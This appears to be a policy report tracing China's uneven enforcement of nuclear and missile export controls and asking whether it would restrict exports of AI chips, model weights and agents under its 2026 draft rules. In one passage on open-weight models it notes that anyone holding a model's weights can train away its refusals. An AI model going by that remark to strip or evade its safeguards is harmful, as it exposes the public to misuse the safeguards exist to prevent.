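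Between 2006 and 2008 China announced three more cases and named the offenders: Zibo Chemet Equipment, Shanghai Smart Chemicals and Jilin Tumen Chemical Light Manufacturing. Lieggi reports that they had made chemical-related exports, probably to Iran and North Korea. She saw the cases as signs of slow progress, and a later seizure of dual-use goods at the North Korean border as evidence that customs was getting better at judging risk.

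In 2005 *Chasing the Dragon* found no evidence of a criminal conviction in any export control case, although Chinese officials had said for years that criminal investigations were under way. China did not publish how many licences it granted or refused, or how often it used the catch-all clause. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the system is strict and has few offenders or is lax and rarely looks for them.

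Part of the problem was a shortage of staff. The Ministry of Commerce division that reviewed sensitive exports had eight to ten employees in 2005, many of them recent graduates. That was roughly one official for every 40,000 entities with trading rights, although only 150 to 200 companies had permission to export controlled goods. The equivalent American bureau employed a few hundred people. Lieggi found that the Chinese staff had not grown by 2010. The ministry was also responsible for promoting exports, which created a conflict of interest, though the US Commerce Department has the same one.

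Customs had more people, about 46,000 officers, but they concentrated on ordinary smuggling, and many did not know the export control rules. Chinese officials themselves described corruption as a lasting weakness. Only about 30 per cent of controlled items had a customs code. The Arms Control Association reported that Dandong, the main crossing to North Korea, lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles and large containers.

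But China could act quickly when it wanted to. In summer 2003, after a warning from American intelligence, it stopped a North Korea-bound shipment of tributyl phosphate, a solvent used to extract plutonium from spent fuel. Staff shortages may explain why officials missed unknown traders, but they don't explain why officials took no visible action for years against Li Fangwei, whom the United States had publicly accused.

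American penalties did more than Chinese ones to bring about the clearest improvement at a large company, the arms maker NORINCO. Unlike most of the small traders, NORINCO wanted business in the United States, which sanctioned it eight times between 2002 and 2005. The company offered to set up an internal compliance programme if Washington lifted the sanctions. Washington refused, but NORINCO set up the programme anyway, with help from two Chinese ministries and outside trainers. In 2008 American officials praised it as an example for other Chinese firms.

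### The official account and its critics

China's official view of export controls has changed a great deal. In 1997 its disarmament ambassador, Sha Zukang, told a UN committee that the supplier regimes held back development, especially in poorer countries. Xinhua's *Full text of White Paper on Arms Control* (2005) said that China had completed the change to a system of export controls based on law. The 2021 white paper *China's Export Controls* opens by calling such controls "a standard international practice".

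In November 2025 the government published another white paper, on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation "in the new era". Like the 2003 paper, it presented China as strictly controlling sensitive exports and defended the right of developing countries to peaceful technology.

Most outside analysts accept China's official account of its export control rules but dispute the results it claims for them. Lieggi found an overwhelming consensus in assessments since 2002 that enforcement was the weakest part of the system. Lincy told the congressional commission in 2021 that entities in China were still supplying nuclear and missile-related items to countries of concern, after nearly two decades of published controls. The wartime shipments to Iran came later, under the stricter rules of 2020 and 2024.

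### What the mineral controls show

China has enforced the same law much more vigorously to protect its position in critical minerals. In July 2023 it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics, would need licences from 1 August. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chip technology for China, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It warned that anyone in a third country who passed them on to the United States would also be liable.

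In April 2025, two days after Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. By May, its exports of rare earth magnets had fallen by about three quarters from a year earlier, and Ford had stopped work at a Chicago car plant because it lacked magnets.

On 9 October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce added five more rare earths to its controls and announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence for some products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Trump and Xi Jinping met three weeks later, and in November China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026. It also suspended the ban on the three metals for American buyers until 27 November 2026, but not the ban on sales to the American military. The licence requirements introduced in April 2025 remained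 in force. In January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to the Japanese military during a dispute over Taiwan.

In 2025 Chinese authorities began a national campaign against mineral smuggling, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced 27 people for smuggling more than 166 tons of antimony. China has never announced a comparable case involving missile or nuclear goods.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because these minerals are easier to control than missile parts. A few large refineries, known to officials, produce most of the minerals, and the minerals are on the control list. Missile parts come from thousands of workshops and often look like ordinary industrial goods. Even with the mineral controls, some Chinese antimony reached American buyers through Thailand and Mexico.

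This defence is more convincing for gyroscopes and pressure gauges than for rocket fuel. The ships that apparently carried sodium perchlorate to Iran in 2026 all loaded at one Chinese port. Bulk shipments like these are about as easy to monitor as antimony exports, so China could probably stop most of them if it gave them the same priority.

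## Why China's behaviour changed, and where it did not

By the early 2000s the Chinese state had given up some of its nuclear and missile exports but not others. The main cases compare as follows:

| Item and buyer | Supplier | Pressure or reward | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb design and enriched uranium, Pakistan | The state | Private protests; prospect of American reactors | 1984: no help with other countries' bombs | No later transfer publicly known |
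| Ring magnets, Pakistan | State nuclear trading company | Threat to export loans | 1996: no help to uninspected plants | Direct state help apparently ended; one trader accused in 2025 |
| Reactors and conversion plant, Iran | State nuclear company | Nuclear agreement with the US; a summit | 1997: no new projects | State largely kept its word; traders sold dual-use goods |
| M-11 missiles, Pakistan | State missile exporter | Two rounds of sanctions, lifted early; satellite launches | 1992 and 1994: restraint on missiles | Apparently delivered in 1992; no complete missiles known after 1994 |
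| Anti-ship missiles, Iran | State companies | Threat of sanctions; a summit | 1997–98: no more sales | Shipments stopped at first; technology continued |
| Missile parts, tools and fuel ingredients, Pakistan and Iran | State companies, then mostly private traders | Waiver in 2000; sanctions since 2001 | 2000: no help "in any way" with nuclear-capable missiles | Continues |
| Power reactors, Pakistan | State nuclear company | Admission to the NSG | 2004: follow NSG guidelines | Five more reactors agreed |

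The Chinese state stopped supplying weapons material and, except possibly to Saudi Arabia, complete missiles above the MTCR's threshold. Sales of components and dual-use goods continued, increasingly through private firms. Reactors are an exception, since a state company still sells Pakistan complete plants, though under inspection.

This split goes back to the 1980s. In October 1987 the Reagan administration froze its plans to loosen controls on technology sales to China because Silkworm anti-ship missiles were reaching Iran. By the following March, China had privately promised to stop exporting them and Washington had lifted the freeze. But Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, report that China went on helping Iran build its own version of the missile.

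China's behaviour changed partly because Pakistan's needs did. Once Pakistan began making its own missiles, it needed steel and guidance equipment more than finished missiles. The political scientist T. V. Paul (2003), in *Chinese-Pakistani Nuclear/Missile Ties and the Balance of Power*, similarly argues that Chinese nuclear supplies fell in the late 1990s because Pakistan already had a working arsenal. Iran, by contrast, still wanted M-9 missiles and a conversion plant when China withdrew, so China gave up sales it could have made.

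### American pressure and rewards

Medeiros argues in *Reluctant Restraint* that American diplomacy played a "significant and enduring role" in changing China's conduct. The book grew out of his doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), for which he spent ten months in China interviewing officials and specialists. He says the United States used access to technology, trade penalties, summits and public censure. For these to work, Chinese officials had to accept that the trade was harmful, the government had to be able to control it, and the buyer could not matter too much to Chinese foreign policy.

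The 1997 pledge on Iran is good evidence for this argument. The NPT did not require China to give up inspected nuclear projects, and almost no government except the United States was pressing it to. Several Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that China's leaders cancelled the power reactors and the conversion plant mainly to improve relations with Washington. The summit was apparently a bigger reward than the American nuclear agreement, which China's nuclear industry had not lobbied hard for because it could already get reactor technology from Russia, France and Canada.

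Sanctions alone explain much less of the change. The United States sanctioned Chinese companies three times between 1991 and 2001 over missile sales to Pakistan, but never over the uranium, the bomb design or the magnets. If sanctions had driven the change, China should have curbed its missile exports more than its nuclear ones, but it curbed nuclear exports more.

Medeiros separates changes that probably would not have happened without American pressure from changes that the pressure only sped up, and finds that most were the second kind. China joined the NPT, for example, largely because views inside the country had shifted. Washington then pushed it to interpret the treaty strictly and to write export rules. But few Chinese policymakers accepted that missiles were unusually dangerous, so the United States had to force concessions on missile exports, and China often interpreted these narrowly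 afterwards.

Other scholars are less sure that the pressure worked. Yuan (2002), in *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, told a congressional commission that the evidence on sanctions was inconclusive. He thought China showed restraint when it expected to gain more from Western technology than it would lose in sales. His view is closer to Medeiros's than it first appears, because a reward works by changing that calculation.

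The timing of the promises is a more serious difficulty, because it fits two explanations. China made many of them shortly before or during meetings with American leaders, as one would expect if pressure worked, but a government that had already decided to stop a sale would also have reason to wait for a summit and ask for something in return. The plan to sell Iran power reactors, for example, had already stalled when China promised to abandon it.

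Medeiros warned in 2002 that sanctions by then did China very little harm and were unlikely to stop the remaining trade in dual-use goods. The trade continued through many more rounds of sanctions, which supports his warning.

### Reputation and learning

Johnston argues in *Social States* that China accepted commitments limiting its own freedom of action because of its diplomats' experience with other delegations. He studies arms control talks and an Asian security forum between 1980 and 2000, where Chinese diplomats copied other delegations' practices, responded to approval and criticism, and in some cases were persuaded.

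China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, in September 1996. After France finished its tests that January, China was the only country still testing. Japan had frozen grant aid in protest, and three Central Asian states near the test site had complained. According to Gill and Medeiros, China's nuclear weapons scientists wanted more tests, while the foreign ministry argued that the country's image as a responsible great power was at stake. China carried out six tests in 25 months, about twice its usual rate, before signing.

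American sanctions did not force China to give up nuclear tests, and the military had to accept a limit it did not want. But the ministry argued for the decision in terms of national interest, and China's new warheads may have been nearly ready. The treaty also restricted China's own weapons rather than its exports, and officials who would give up nuclear tests to protect the country's reputation would not necessarily care as much about a shipment of gyroscopes.

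Concern for reputation helps explain why nuclear exports improved more than missile exports. Yuan observes that China largely complied with treaties open to all countries but remained critical of the smaller supplier groups. Nearly every state belonged to the NPT, including the developing countries whose opinion China valued. Ignoring the MTCR mainly annoyed the United States and its allies.

Yuan also lists embarrassments that preceded China's decision to join the NPT. Leaks had exposed the reactor China was building in Algeria, inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, and France had announced that it would join, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty.

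A wish for international approval cannot explain China's 1997 pledge on Iran, because China insisted on keeping the text secret. Membership of the NSG did not stop China from selling reactors to Pakistan, and Chinese diplomats had been attending the group's meetings for more than a decade before China agreed to build Chashma-5. Learning of the kind Johnston describes would affect private traders only if the diplomats could get the rest of the government to act on it.

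### Security interests and the rivalry with India

Chinese leaders also came to see some proliferation as dangerous to China. Yuan's main example is North Korea. If it acquired nuclear weapons, South Korea and Japan might follow, and its missile tests gave Japan a reason to take part in American missile defence. According to Iran Watch, Chinese state companies had little involvement in North Korea's nuclear programme, although technology from Pakistan's Chinese-assisted programme is believed to have reached North Korea through Khan's network.

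China's interests in the Persian Gulf are harder to determine, because its need for oil could have led it either to restrict its sales to Iran or to continue them. American officials argued in the 1990s that China would need oil from the region and should not arm a country that could attack shipping there. The Chinese defence minister, Chi Haotian, promised to "consider these points". But Paul regards the same need for oil as a reason for China to preserve its missile ties with the region.

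Paul argues that China aided Pakistan because of the balance of power with India. A nuclear-armed Pakistan forces India to prepare for war on two fronts and keeps it occupied in South Asia, where other countries treat it as Pakistan's rival rather than China's equal. He cites data showing that most Chinese arms exports went to countries bordering India. In the Middle East, by contrast, he thinks China mainly wanted influence and leverage over the United States, and could trade that leverage for something better.

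Hiim (2018), in *China and International Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, makes a broader version of this argument, in which a supplier considers how its rivals might change their nuclear forces in response, how valuable the buyer is, and how hard other governments are pressing it to stop. On this view, China was a "selective and strategic" supporter of countries seeking the bomb.

Pakistan apparently received 34 M-11 missiles from China in November 1992, while Iran received none. Gill and Medeiros cite evidence that China was close to sending M-9s and M-11s to Iran in late 1991 and again in late 1992. The United States opposed sales to both countries, and in 1991 alone it sent six senior officials to Beijing to discuss M-series missiles. American pressure and Chinese promises were much the same in the two cases, so the difference was probably how much China valued each buyer. China may also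 have felt more bound to deliver to Pakistan, which had signed its contract in 1988.

China's sales to India are the main problem for this theory. Chinese heavy water helped India avoid inspections in the 1980s, and in 1995, according to Yuan, China sent fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, this time under safeguards. A government trying to contain India would not have sold it the heavy water. Money explains that trade better, and it played a part in the missile trade too. Gill and Medeiros describe how three research academies, short of funds after military cuts, designed the M-series for export and named it after the English word "missile". When the foreign ministry raised concerns about arms deals, officials at one large exporter replied that their main mission was to raise money for China's modernisation, and that this mission should not give way to "foreign affairs".

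Paul's theory is also difficult to disprove, because he treats continued Chinese help to Pakistan as evidence of balancing and explains any decline in nuclear help by concluding that Pakistan no longer needs it. Hiim argues in *Persistent supporter* that China continued to help Pakistan's weapons programme in subtler ways. The Congressional Research Service, citing official American sources, reports that Beijing has ended its direct involvement in nuclear transfers. Both could be right if the government stopped making transfers itself but allowed companies to continue them.

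### Could China have stopped the private sales?

In 2004 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency testified that "in some cases" Chinese entities had acted without the government's knowledge. Analysts disagree about how often this happened. Paul thinks the government's lack of knowledge can explain only rare and isolated sales, because companies could not have broken China's commitments for years in such a sensitive field without the leadership finding out.

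Gill and Medeiros give reasons to take the confusion more seriously. In the 1980s, one department of the foreign ministry had seen a draft of the MTCR's guidelines but did not know that another was negotiating a missile sale to Saudi Arabia that would violate them. A reorganisation in March 1998 abolished the committee that coordinated arms exports and left it unclear who had taken over some of its work. Officials also struggled to tell the growing number of small exporters about the rules. But the Central Military Commission approved sales like the Saudi one, often without telling the diplomats who would have to defend them, so the Saudi case does not show that the leadership was ignorant.

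Medeiros ranks weak institutions below the other influences he studied, because a government can strengthen them if its leaders want to. China's nuclear controls, for example, improved greatly between the early 1980s and 2001. Van Diepen reasons the same way in saying that inaction "over time" becomes a choice. Poor controls were a good excuse in 1990, when China was only beginning to write export rules, but they are a much weaker one after two decades of warnings, during which China became able to enforce strict controls on minerals.

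His argument holds better for some sellers than for others. Even a well-run customs service will miss some new companies that ship ordinary-looking valves. China's inaction is much clearer in the case of Li Fangwei, whom the United States had publicly accused for years.

Lack of enforcement capacity is least convincing as an explanation for exports by state companies, whose managers Beijing could dismiss at any time. Wuhan Sanjiang, a state-owned exporter that the United States sanctioned over Iran, also sold the vehicles that North Korea turned into missile launchers. Iran Watch reports that the company shipped defence goods to Pakistan's main developer of solid-fuel missiles in 2014, and that in 2017 it sent parts suitable for missile launchers to another Pakistani organisation. Some of these exports may have been legal.

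Iran Watch concludes that the trade is tolerated, "if not openly encouraged", by the Chinese state. The evidence that China tolerates it is strong, but Van Diepen's argument cannot show why. Officials may think that enforcement is not worth the trouble, or they may quietly welcome the help that the sales give Pakistan and Iran. Yuan also raises the possibility that China sometimes deliberately fails to enforce its promises, to retaliate against the United States or keep something to bargain with.

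### China's account and the link to Taiwan

Chinese officials have generally defended acknowledged sales as legal. In 1997 a foreign ministry spokesman, Cui Tiankai, said it was "totally appropriate and legal" to sell Iran conventional weapons in small amounts. China also defended its inspected nuclear projects in Iran as legal, and it was right about the law in both cases.

Beijing also accuses the United States of double standards. Yuan reports that American missile defence plans and the Senate's refusal to ratify the test ban treaty had badly damaged US credibility in China. The later nuclear exemption for India gave China another example. Chinese officials say rules should come from bodies in which all countries have a say, and they reject unilateral US sanctions.

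China has not always followed that principle itself. In June 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, the UN Security Council, including China, adopted Resolution 1172. It asked all states to prevent exports to either country's nuclear weapons or missile programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service. China repeatedly cited the resolution against India. Yet Chinese missile parts were reportedly still reaching Pakistan in 2001.

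China's most specific complaint concerns Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing regards the sales that followed as a breach of that commitment, and asks why it should limit its own exports while they continue. Washington has always refused to treat arms for Taiwan as a proliferation issue. Medeiros found that the link between these sales and China's exports was nonetheless widely accepted in China, especially in the armed forces.

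The US sale of F-16s to Taiwan, the usual example, cannot have caused China's sale of M-11 missiles to Pakistan. Bush announced the F-16 sale two months before the M-11s reportedly reached Pakistan, but Pakistan had ordered them four years earlier. The F-16 sale may still have removed a reason for China to delay or cancel the missile sale.

Evidence of the link is clearer elsewhere. In 1998 and 1999 China did not report its arms trade to the UN's register of conventional weapons. Its official reason was that the United States had listed American arms sales to Taiwan there. Missile defence then added to the dispute, because it might protect Taiwan and weaken China's small nuclear force. Medeiros (2001) described missile defence as one of the central security disputes between China and the United States, and his thesis found that China had gone back on some missile commitments in response.

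The link with Taiwan undermines another of China's defences, that it was unaware of the missile sales. If Beijing was using the sales as leverage, restricting or permitting them in response to American policy, it must have known about them and been able to control them.

### Causes that moved together

The explanations are hard to test separately because several possible causes were usually present at once. When China joined the NPT and first promised to follow the MTCR, it was trying to end its isolation after the Tiananmen crackdown. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, so Washington no longer needed China as a partner against it and had less reason to overlook its exports. American sanctions were also in force. In 1997 China wanted a successful summit, the United States was offering nuclear trade, and the most valuable Iranian contract had already stalled. Several of these factors probably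 influenced the decision.

In 2000 Gill and Medeiros warned that China might resume nuclear cooperation with Iran if its relations with the United States became much worse. A Chinese diplomat had told one of them in late 1997 that Beijing had kept that option. Relations did become much worse, and the rewards for China's restraint lost their value, but no public evidence shows that China returned to building sensitive nuclear plants in Iran. This suggests that its restraint no longer depended only on the original bargain. It is only partial evidence, however, because UN sanctions prohibited much of that work from 2006 to 2015 and Iran could by then run its conversion plant without Chinese help.

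Chinese records of the leaders' discussions might show which considerations mattered most, but they are not public. Much of the best evidence about motives comes from interviews with officials whom the researchers could not name.

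## Whether China would enforce controls on the spread of AI

China added its first group of AI technologies to its export rules in 2020 and proposed adding a much larger group in October 2026. It has forced an American company to give up its purchase of an AI firm, but it still lets Chinese developers publish powerful models that anyone in the world can download.

Controls on the spread of AI could cover several things:

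- chips, which developers need in large numbers to train and run advanced models
- model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model
- training know-how, including code, data and the experience of engineers
- remote access, in which a customer uses a model or computing power over the internet without ever holding it

Blocking a company's sale to one foreign buyer is ordinary export control. China would find it harder to stop companies from publishing model weights, because its leaders have so far encouraged the practice. To honour an agreement with the United States, China would have to do one or both even while the two governments were quarrelling about something else. They have no such agreement, though in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI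 exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### TikTok and the technology catalogue

China's main tool for controlling technology exports is a catalogue kept by its commerce and science ministries, separate from the control lists for dual-use goods. According to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the first part of the catalogue lists technologies that nobody may export. The second part, which is much longer, lists technologies whose export is restricted, which in practice means that exporters need a licence. The export control law of 2020 gives the authorities further powers because it covers technology and data as well as goods.

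In August 2020 the ministries added five AI technologies to the catalogue. Steptoe's *China updates its catalogue of technologies prohibited and restricted from export* lists them as speech synthesis, voice recognition, exam marking, AI user interfaces and personalised recommendations. None has much to do with weapons, but personalised recommendations are central to TikTok. Earlier that month Donald Trump had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business.

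Analysts quoted by CEP Magazine (2020) believed that the new entry covered TikTok and that ByteDance would therefore need Beijing's permission to sell the technology. The review would take at least 30 days. No sale went through that year, although American court rulings were also an obstacle. The case shows that Beijing could quickly impose export controls on a valuable technology. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because ByteDance did not want to sell and had no reason to evade the rule.

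The ministries also remove entries from the catalogue, cutting it from 164 items to 134 in December 2023, according to Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023).

### The reversal of the Manus sale

Beijing faced a harder case when the AI company Butterfly Effect wanted to sell itself to Meta, the owner of Facebook. Butterfly Effect developed Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The company started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025 it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. That December, Meta announced that it was buying the company for more than $2 billion.

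On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. On 27 April, the country's planning agency banned the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw. The agency gave no reasons, and the deal seemed to have closed already, according to *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026). Meta said it had complied with the law, but by August the companies were unwinding the deal, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

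The agency acted under China's rules on foreign investment, not the technology catalogue. Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector. He thinks the authorities were also worried about losing algorithms, data and skilled staff, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape Chinese rules. In his view, they look at where a company's technology and people came from and pay little attention to where its parent is registered.

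That approach would also work against missile suppliers. Officials who can identify who is behind a holding company in Singapore should be able to recognise front companies that share an address in Dalian, as several of Li Fangwei's did.

The ban came about four months after Meta took over, and nobody has said publicly what Meta had learned by then. Even if a regulator orders a buyer to return shares and delete data, the buyer's engineers still know what they have read. Similarly, Iran kept the designs for the Isfahan conversion plant after China withdrew, and used them to finish it.

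In both AI cases, Beijing was keeping a Chinese asset out of American hands. Its restrictions on gallium and rare earths also helped its position in a dispute with Washington. None of these cases shows whether Beijing would stop a Chinese company from selling something dangerous to a friendly country.

### The draft rules of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) explained why in a published Q&A, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It said it wanted to keep AI under human control and warned that "non-state actors" could use some of the technology to attack infrastructure, defence systems or government networks. It also called for international cooperation against the "proliferation" of AI, using the same Chinese word that is used for nuclear proliferation.

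The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. AI tools that help find security flaws in software would need an export licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports two more proposed bans, on the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data and on agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The entries on malicious code and security flaws resemble non-proliferation controls, while the other two mainly protect China's own secrets.

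How the draft treats a restricted model depends on how it leaves the country:

| Way of supplying a restricted model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installing it locally abroad | Licence required |
| Installing it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Access through an API (a link between the customer's software and the developer's servers), a website or an app | Not controlled |
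| A light version that runs on the user's own device | Not controlled |

Technology that is already public, through an open release or an academic paper, would be exempt.

If the aim is to keep dangerous tools from unknown users, these rules are the wrong way round. A developer needs a proper licence to install a model for one identified foreign bank, but gets a licence automatically if it publishes the same model for everybody. The ministry said companies could export more or less as soon as they had filed when a model is published, and described this as support for open-source AI. It did not explain how it would treat a general-purpose model that can also write malicious code, which is the most important case for safety.

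An automatic licence still gives the government advance notice, and the ministry could later start refusing some applications. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke also reads the draft as a sign that Beijing wants to make clear it can shut off the outflow of models, though she thinks it is not doing so.

One part of the plan took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before selling any of the listed technologies to a foreign owner or licensing them for use abroad. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires them to state the recipient, destination country, purpose and price. The requirement also covers exports already under way. This is stricter than the missile pledge of November 2000, from which China insisted on exempting contracts it had already signed.

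But companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, which allows misleading descriptions, such as "off-road trucks" for the vehicles sent to North Korea.

Open releases continued after the announcement. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with state television said the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The weights of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, became public while the draft was open for comment, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

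### Why nobody can recall a released model

A navy or a customs service can stop a shipment at any point before it arrives. Singapore did so in 2007 with a container of missile fuel ingredients bound for Iran. Weights travel over ordinary internet connections. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, and someone downloads it over a fast office line that carries a billion bits a second:

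1,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 = 8,000,000,000,000 bits

8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

Anyone who downloads a published AI model can copy it at almost no cost. China could force Iran to build far fewer missiles by stopping 24 of every 25 shipments of rocket fuel chemicals, but if China deleted the same share of a model's copies, people could use the remaining ones to replace them within days. Beijing could order the developer to take the model's weights down, but people abroad would keep the copies they had.

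Any control on the weights therefore has to take effect before they are published. The October draft's exemption for public technology reflects this, since requiring a licence for something anyone can already download would achieve nothing.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hardware is the obvious chokepoint. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. A small criminal group could not easily buy that much hardware, though it could rent some or use a smaller model. Models also become outdated, so a government can limit the harm from one release by blocking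 the next.

### AI compared with missiles and nuclear goods

China largely stopped supplying weapons material and complete large missiles but did not stop the trade in parts and chemicals. AI models have something in common with both groups:

| | Complete missiles and nuclear plants | Missile parts and chemicals | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese suppliers | A few state companies | Thousands of workshops and traders | A few large developers |
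| Cost of another copy | As much as the first missile or much of the first plant | The price of another batch | Almost nothing |
| Ease of detection | Fairly high: satellites can see plants and launchers | Low: goods look like ordinary trade | High for open releases, very low for private transfers |
| Commercial stake | Modest for China as a whole | Small for China, large for the traders | Large and growing |
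| Agreed threshold | 500 kg and 300 km for missiles; trigger list for nuclear goods | Control lists and catch-all rules | None |
| Existing regime | NPT, NSG and MTCR | The same regimes, plus UN sanctions at times | None |
| American leverage | Reactors, satellite launches and summits | Sanctions, which small traders can ignore | Chips, which Washington already restricts |

The best reason to think China could control AI exports is that there are few suppliers. The state knows who the leading developers are, and their engineers and offices are in China, although it does not own most of them, as it does CNNC. Unlike a graphite trader, they cannot carry on under a new name. But once a developer publishes its weights, everyone who downloads them becomes a possible supplier.

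The public release of an AI model is also easier to detect than a missile transfer, because anyone can check whether the model is on a download site. American agencies argued for years about what was in the crates at Sargodha air base. A private transfer of a model would be hard to detect, because an engineer could carry the weights abroad on a portable drive, which would not show up in satellite images.

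A threshold for AI controls would be difficult to set. The missile regime's numbers have lasted for almost 40 years, but nobody has found equivalent numbers for AI. A limit on the computing power used in training would soon be out of date as methods improved. A limit on what a model can do would depend on tests that developers and governments would argue over.

The principle of "inherent capability", which China accepted for missiles in 1994 during the M-11 dispute, would also suit open weights. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Evaluators would therefore have to test a model with its safeguards removed.

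A promise to restrict open AI models, however, would cost China much more business than its promise to end nuclear projects in Iran did. The reactor sale to Iran had already stalled when China made that promise, while open models are now winning Chinese companies customers around the world.

### Chip controls and distillation

China would enter any agreement on AI while under American export controls. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions have helped keep the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies are finding ways around them.

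The chip restrictions are partly self-defeating as a way to limit the spread of AI, because they encourage open releases. Webster explains that Chinese developers lack the chips to serve many users while also training their next models. If they publish the weights, other people run the model on their own hardware, and the developer still gains attention, investment and recruits. He adds that cheap open models undercut expensive American ones, which might appeal to Chinese leaders who want to retaliate for the restrictions.

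Washington could offer to relax its controls on chip exports in return for restraint, as it once offered reactors and satellite launches. Chips would probably tempt China more than either did, but they would also help it build the advanced models whose spread worries Washington. American officials had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they feared that satellite launches would improve China's missiles, though the launch contracts were at least separate from the missiles that China was promising not to sell.

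The two countries also disagree over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

The dispute makes cooperation harder, since the United States would be asking China to guard models that it accuses Chinese companies of partly copying. It also exposes a gap in China's own draft, which leaves API access uncontrolled. If distillation works as well as the accusation implies, a foreign developer could use it to copy much of a restricted Chinese model through an API. Beijing may accept that risk because API customers pay and the Chinese developer can cut them off.

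### The case that China would enforce

Few people doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing model weights. Webster writes that it "certainly has the ability" to do so, by legal or other means. He concludes that officials did not consider the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

Some observers concluded from the Manus case that China is also willing to enforce controls. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan and colleagues that China was showing it would "play hardball" over AI talent and capabilities. Zhou expects the authorities to apply the investment rules aggressively to other AI deals. But both were talking about foreign takeovers, where China loses little by stopping an asset from leaving.

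China's self-interest is a stronger reason to expect it to enforce controls on AI. Chinese leaders apparently saw little danger to China from M-11 missiles in Pakistan, but anyone who downloads a model that can break into computer networks could use it against Chinese banks and power stations. According to AsiaOne, the hacking abilities of recent American models such as Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing. Medeiros found in his study of the 1990s that American pressure worked only when Chinese officials accepted that an export was harmful, and they have begun to say this about AI without being pressed.

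In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Analysts warned that month that the rules might be about to change, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). The October draft is much milder than what was reportedly discussed, since it does not restrict API access and approves open releases automatically.

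### The case that it would not

The most direct evidence on whether China would enforce controls is that it keeps allowing open-source AI releases. In a speech on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping urged the world to "encourage open source and openness". Webster warns against reading this as unconditional support, because Xi also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

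Webster also doubts the common prediction that the Communist Party will close the models because dissidents might use them. Anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience has to get through identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI. He considers the cyber threat a more plausible reason for closing them. But a joint American and British government assessment found that recent leading Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive hacking, so Beijing may not feel much urgency yet.

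The missile trade gives reason for more general pessimism. Iran Watch and Vann Van Diepen see China's weak enforcement of missile controls as tolerance or choice. They were not writing about AI, but Beijing could make the same choice again if it thinks the harm from a model will fall mostly on other countries. The October statement already promises easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for building their AI capacity, sharing technology and writing joint rules.

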